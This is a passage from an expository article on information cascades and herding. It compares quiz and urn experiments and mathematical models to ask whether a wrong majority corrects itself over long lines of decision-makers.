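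Combining the data also distorts the estimate of the herders' rule in two opposite ways. Students who know the answer ignore the counts, which makes the average response flatter. Mixing easy and hard questions makes it steeper, because on easy questions the counts of correct answers are high and the next student is also likely to answer correctly. Eguíluz and colleagues note that a better model would account for who knows the answer.

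Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, examined the final shares instead of the copying rule, using the questions from both years that 40 to 60 percent of students answered correctly alone. A curve with one peak fit the final shares best when students answered alone, and a curve with two peaks fit best when they saw earlier answers. This is consistent with two equilibria, but the selection mixes slightly misleading questions with questions that most people get right. Copying would push the shares for these two kinds of question in opposite directions, which could create two peaks even if each question had only one possible outcome.

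### Larger groups

Frey and van de Rijt ran a similar test with other participants in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*. In the laboratory, they compared answers to 25 questions from people who saw earlier answers and people who answered independently. Independent answers produced more correct majorities in every session but one, which was a tie. In one session, the majority was correct on 24 questions without social influence and on 17 with it.

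One hundred people then answered each question online. According to the European University Institute's news item *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. But when the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers.

The contrast between easy and difficult questions matches the voting model's prediction, but 100 answers are too few to show that a wrong majority is permanent. Suppose the 2011 copying rule applies and 30 percent of the first ten answers are correct. If the share of correct answers then follows its average course, it reaches 50 percent after about 80 answers when 80 percent of people are herders. When 90 percent are herders, which is still below the estimated critical share of 93.4 percent, it takes almost 10,000 answers.

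## Does a wrong majority correct itself when everyone has private evidence?

In the quiz experiments, nobody could tell which students knew an answer and which shared a misconception. Urn experiments avoid this problem because every participant sees a private ball whose accuracy the experimenter has chosen. Two research groups ran such experiments with dozens of people in line. Economists in California found that wrong majorities break up and tend to correct themselves, but Hino, Mori and their colleagues in Japan concluded that a wrong majority can last forever if the balls are only weakly informative. The groups' observations conflict less than their conclusions, which are about much longer lines than either group tested.

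### Cascades that break

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people for correct guesses in a two-urn game like the one described earlier. In most rounds where the first guesses agreed, later participants followed them and a cascade formed.

Only six people guessed in each round, too few to show how long a cascade lasts. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used lines of 20 and 40 people. The numbers below come from the 2004 working paper that first described the experiment. The participants, students at Caltech and UCLA, saw each guess on their screens as it was made, so they knew the order of all earlier guesses. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. The private ball indicated the correct answer with probability 5/9 or 6/9.

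Under the rational theory, nearly every line should form one cascade that never breaks. Goeree and colleagues counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two guesses and as breaking when somebody chose the other urn. The first cascade lasted to the end in only 25 of their 322 lines. The average line had between three and eight cascades, depending on the setting. Cascades lasted an average of two or three guesses in three of the four settings and almost eight in the other.

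Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 percent held a ball that contradicted it, so their guesses gave the others new evidence. The table shows what happened when a new cascade followed a broken one.

| Accuracy of the ball | People in line | Lines | Lines with an unbroken cascade | Correct cascades followed by a wrong one | Wrong cascades followed by a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 7% | 23% |
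| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 6% | 11% |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 9% | 31% |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 1% | 20% |

In every setting, wrong cascades gave way to correct ones more often than the reverse, which is what Goeree and colleagues mean by self-correction. But most wrong cascades that broke re-formed around the same wrong urn. In the lines of 40 with the weaker balls, this happened eight times out of nine. In two lines, every guess was wrong.

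Copying only partly explains wrong majorities. If each ball has a 5/9 chance of indicating the correct urn, the majority of 39 independent balls indicates the wrong one about 24 percent of the time, so even a group that pooled its evidence perfectly would be wrong that often.

Cascades also lasted much longer when the balls were more accurate. In an additional session with an accuracy of 3/4, 28 of 30 lines of 20 people kept an unbroken cascade. So the description of cascades as short-lived applies when private evidence is weak.

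### Noisy choices

Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Let π be a person's belief that urn A is correct, based on the earlier guesses and the private ball. The person then chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π))).

This equals ½[1 + tanh λ(π − ½)], the tanh herder's rule with the belief π in place of the vote share z.

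The best fit to all the data was λ = 6.12. Suppose balls are right 2/3 of the time and the earlier guesses imply odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. Someone whose ball points to B puts the odds of A at 2 to 1 and chooses A with probability 0.88. If the ball points to A, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 0.99. Someone who chooses B is therefore much more likely to have a ball that points to B than someone who chooses A. Others can infer this, so a guess of B lowers the public odds from 4 to about 2.2, while another guess of A raises them only to about 4.15.

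Every guess here provides some evidence, unlike in a rational cascade. Goeree and colleagues prove that the public belief in the correct urn approaches certainty as the number of guessers grows without limit.

They got a better fit by allowing for people to overweight their own ball. In that fit, a person's own ball counts as much as about two and a half balls, and λ falls to 4.23. With this λ, a person who is certain of the correct urn still chooses the other one 1.4 percent of the time, so the long-run share of correct guesses is about 98.6 percent in every line. In the voting model's terms, the line is always in the one-peak phase.

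Correction can take a very long time, however. Suppose the public odds favour the wrong urn by 5 to 1, and people behave as in the second fit. If balls are right 6/9 of the time, about 55 percent of people with a contrary ball go against the majority, and the odds return to even after about a dozen guesses if they follow their average course. If balls are right only 5/9 of the time, 11 percent of people with a contrary ball go against the majority, as do 3 percent of those with a confirming ball. Their guesses are therefore weak evidence, and the odds take many hundreds of guesses to return to even. So in the model of Goeree and colleagues, most of the correction with weak balls happens well after the fortieth person.

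The proof also assumes that people know how noisy others' choices are and update their beliefs accordingly. This is the main theoretical difference from the voting model, where a tanh herder responds only to the current percentages. A person in the model of Goeree and colleagues keeps learning from the record and may conclude that the majority is wrong after seeing many people depart from it.

### Evidence strong enough to overturn any majority

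Rational people can also escape a wrong majority without making mistakes if some of them have very strong private evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that this depends on whether the strength of a private signal has an upper limit.

In the two-urn example, learning stops once the earlier guesses outweigh the evidence from any single ball. The same happens with any signal of limited strength, although people may approach this point without reaching it.

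Suppose instead that each person receives a private number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if A is correct and 2 − 2s if B is. The number multiplies the odds in favour of A by s/(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1. However strongly the public odds favour B, someone may therefore receive a number close enough to 1 that they choose A.

The public odds can't settle at a finite value, because some people would still act on their own signals there. Their guesses would keep giving observers new evidence of about constant strength, which would push the odds further. Correct updating also rarely produces strong confidence in the wrong urn. If the odds start even, the chance that they ever reach k to 1 against the truth is at most 1/k. The odds must therefore approach certainty in the correct urn.

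Even so, a wrong majority can last a very long time. Suppose A is correct and everyone so far has chosen B. In the example with the number s, each guess of B adds about 2 to the odds in its favour, so after t guesses the odds are roughly 2t to 1. The chance that the next person's evidence outweighs those odds is then about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so somebody eventually chooses A, but the average wait is infinite. That guess is so surprising that it shifts the public odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of A.

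People can still disagree under Smith and Sørensen's result. If they have different preferences, beliefs can settle at a point where the record no longer helps anyone decide, and both options continue to attract some people in each group.

A ball drawn from an urn always provides limited evidence, so this argument cannot explain the corrections that Goeree and colleagues saw. The argument is also hard to apply outside the laboratory because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the 2024 version of their survey, no data can show whether decisive signals are extremely rare or don't exist.

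A wrong majority can also persist despite a steady supply of new evidence if people misread it. In the voting model, independents supply evidence forever, but digital herders ignore everything except which side leads. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a related model in which some people see only their own signal and the others update their beliefs from earlier choices. If the people in the second group roughly know how many people copy, they eventually choose correctly. If they greatly underestimate this number, they mistake copied choices for independent evidence, and a wrong majority can become permanent. Whether a majority corrects itself therefore depends on how people interpret earlier choices, which only experiments can show.

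### Four levels of private evidence

Hino and colleagues ran their main experiment at Kitasato University between 2013 and 2015. They used balls that were right with probability 5/9, 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9. The groups in the three years had 126, 109 and 121 members, 356 in all, but 39 members of the second group and 10 of the third had already taken part, so there were 307 different students.

A tablet showed each student the colour of one ball and how many earlier students had chosen each urn, but not the order of their choices. Students also stated how confident they were, and learned the correct answer after each question. A correct choice earned five or ten yen (four or eight cents).

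After about 15 students, the influence of the ball and of the earlier choices barely changed. From then on, a student's choice correlated at about 0.3 with the ball and about 0.6 with the share of earlier choices. In the simplified cascade model, more than 99 percent of lines would be in a cascade by then, and the balls would hardly matter. Real students relied more on earlier choices than on their own balls, but their choices still added new evidence to each line.

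Unlike herders and independents, every student had both a ball and earlier votes to go on. But if each student followed the ball with probability 1 − p and otherwise copied, the votes would follow the same rules as in the voting model. At the weaker signals, a correlation of 0.3 with the ball corresponds very roughly to p = 0.7. With that share of digital herders, a wrong majority could last even if the balls were perfectly accurate. Whether it can last therefore depends again on the shape of the students' copying rule.

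### From choices to a response curve

Hino and colleagues estimated this rule from all choices after the fifteenth. They grouped the choices by the share of earlier students who had been correct, and calculated how often students with a correct ball chose correctly in each group. This also gives the behaviour of students with a wrong ball, because a correct ball against a wrong majority is the mirror image of a wrong ball against a correct one.

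If f₁(z) and f₀(z) are the chances of a correct choice with a correct and a wrong ball, the response function is

f(z) = q f₁(z) + (1 − q) f₀(z).

Suppose 80 percent of students follow their ball when the earlier choices are evenly split. Then f(½) is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.53 for q = 5/9 and 0.73 for q = 8/9. More accurate balls also raise the curve at other shares. If they raise it enough, it no longer meets the diagonal below an even split, and the bad equilibrium disappears. The control parameter here is the accuracy of the evidence, but in the quiz experiments, it was the share of herders.

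The next table compares the estimated curves with the simplified cascade model, in which the lasting influence of the first choice is c = q(1 − q)/(q² + (1 − q)²).

| Accuracy of the ball, q | Lines | Average length | Long-run accuracy in the cascade model | c in the cascade model | Stable points of the measured curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 200 | 63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | two |
| 6/9 | 200 | 63 | 0.80 | 0.40 | one, and possibly a touchpoint |
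| 7/9 | 200 | 54 | 0.92 | 0.26 | apparently one |
| 8/9 | 400 | 60.5 | 0.98 | 0.12 | one |

At 5/9 the curve crosses the diagonal three times, with an unstable share between two stable ones. At 6/9 it seems to touch the diagonal at a low share, where a line could settle, but the measurement error is too large to tell whether the curve touches the diagonal, crosses it or narrowly misses it. At 7/9 there seems to be a single stable point, although the curve runs close to the diagonal elsewhere. At 8/9 the gap between the curve and the diagonal is wider.

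Even there, the statistical evidence is incomplete. Lines with accurate balls rarely stay near an even split, so there were few choices from which to estimate the middle of the curve. Hino and colleagues say that establishing a single stable point at 8/9 would require four times as many questions, or 1,600, and suggest running such an experiment online.

### Why the simple model has no transition

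The cascade model fits the students' average accuracy fairly well, but many sets of outcomes can produce the same average. At q = 2/3, the model's accuracy is 80 percent because one line in five ends up almost entirely wrong. If 80 percent of people chose correctly in every line, the average would be the same, but no line would have a lasting wrong majority.

In this model, a wrong cascade remains possible for every q below 1, and c falls smoothly to zero at q = 1. The students' curves instead lose their second stable point somewhere between 5/9 and 8/9, which is the transition Hino and colleagues report.

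The models also differ in how fast the influence of the first choice, C(t), approaches its limit. In the cascade model at q = 2/3, C(t) is 0.44 for the third person and falls to 0.40 by the eleventh. With the measured curves, C(t) changes slowly over thousands of choices.

At 8/9, the data barely distinguish the two accounts. The cascade model gives c = 0.12, while a single stable point requires c = 0. If the first students followed their balls, only about 44 of the 400 lines began with a wrong choice, so the standard error of C(t) at a single position is about 0.05. Averaging over later positions reduces this error only slightly, because the choices within a line are correlated. The persistent effect of the private balls is stronger evidence against the cascade model than the estimated limit at 8/9.

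### From sixty people to a million

The observed C(t) fluctuated around 0.25 for accuracies of 5/9 and 6/9. For 7/9 and 8/9 it fell to small values, but Hino and colleagues couldn't tell from the observations alone whether C(t) was falling to zero. An earlier trial with 33 students, in lines of only 33, gave values around 0.2 for accuracies of 8/15, 5/9 and 6/9.

Mori and colleagues analysed the lines with accuracies of 5/9 and 6/9 separately and concluded that c is positive in both cases. They inferred the limit by fitting data from lines of 63 with a curve that levels off at a constant. A positive limit would show that some wrong majorities last, but a limit of zero would not prove that wrong majorities correct themselves, because two stable points could exist even if the first choice had no effect on which one a line approaches.

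Hino and colleagues instead extended the lines mathematically. They started from the observed counts at the end of the experiment, applied the measured response curve to calculate the probabilities for the next choice, and repeated this up to the millionth choice. The results were:

- At 5/9, C(t) levels off above zero, and the vote shares form two clear peaks.
- At 6/9, there are also two peaks, but the lower one is broad, and C(t) changes too slowly to determine its limit.
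- At 7/9, C(t) is still positive after a million choices, and some wrong majorities remain, although the curve's single stable point implies that they eventually disappear.
- At 8/9, C(t) falls slowly towards zero, and the early wrong majorities are gone after a million choices.

The paper's abstract lists 6/9 among the cases with positive c, which is more definite than this evidence allows. If the curve only touches the diagonal, the remaining distance from the limit shrinks as 1/log t, so it would fall by only 70 percent between the 63rd and the millionth choice.

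The experiment covers less than a hundredth of a percent of the extrapolated line. The rest relies on Weber's law, the assumption that only percentages matter. If longer records make people follow the majority more firmly, wrong majorities will last longer than calculated. If people instead learn to distrust a majority that many others have rejected, the bad equilibrium could disappear even at 5/9.

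The variance of the share of correct choices is a more direct sign of two outcomes, but it also changes slowly. It fell as t^(−0.24) at 7/9 and t^(−0.34) at 8/9. At these rates, reducing it to a tenth takes about 14,000 and 900 times as many choices, respectively. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise point out that very slow social learning can look just like learning that has stopped.

A rising share of correct votes also doesn't prove that the correct option will win. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt reanalysed experiments in which the information shown to participants at first strongly favoured inferior options. The better options gained popularity in every experiment, and van de Rijt argues that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. But the share of correct votes can also rise to an equilibrium where most votes are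 still wrong. With tanh herders at λ = 3.8, p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, a share that starts at 5 percent would on average climb to 19 percent and stop there. A rising share rules out a lasting wrong majority only if it continues past the point where such an equilibrium could lie.

### Counts and sequences

Mori and colleagues note that participants in the California urn experiment saw every guess in order, while students in the Japanese one saw only the totals. This difference could explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments.

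Suppose seven people guess A, A, A, A, A, B, B. Under Goeree and colleagues' counting rule, the first two guesses are evidence for A and start a cascade. The next three add no evidence, because those people would have chosen A whichever ball they drew. The first B probably comes from someone whose ball favored B, so it cancels one of the first two guesses, and the second B cancels the other. An eighth person who sees the order should therefore treat the evidence as balanced and follow their own ball. Someone who sees only a count of five to two may well choose A.

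Knowing the order of guesses thus lets people recognize copied ones and give more weight to people who break with the majority. Mann (2021), in *Optimal Use of Simplified Social Information in Sequential Decision-Making*, notes that full sequences can take a lot of effort to perceive and process, so animals may rely on simpler information. The best response to totals then has to be worked out separately from the best response to a sequence. People making real decisions also often see only totals, such as sales figures, so the Japanese display isn't unrealistic.

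But hiding the order of the votes doesn't by itself make a wrong majority permanent. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, rational people who see only totals should sometimes follow the minority. If some people have better signals than others, a small minority may consist of well-informed people who arrived late and rejected the majority. Seeing only totals therefore doesn't force people to favor the majority, so a response curve that always rises with the majority is a finding about how these students used the totals.

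Neither experiment compared the two displays in the same population. The experiments also differed in pay, in the students they recruited and in what the researchers measured. Goeree and colleagues counted switches between short cascades, while Hino and colleagues followed the share of all choices. In the sequence above, the cascade has already broken, but A still has 71 percent of the guesses. Showing totals to some groups and full sequences to others, with the same balls and payments, would test whether the display matters. A difference in the response curves would support this explanation, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from lines of 60 people to judge whether a wrong majority is permanent.
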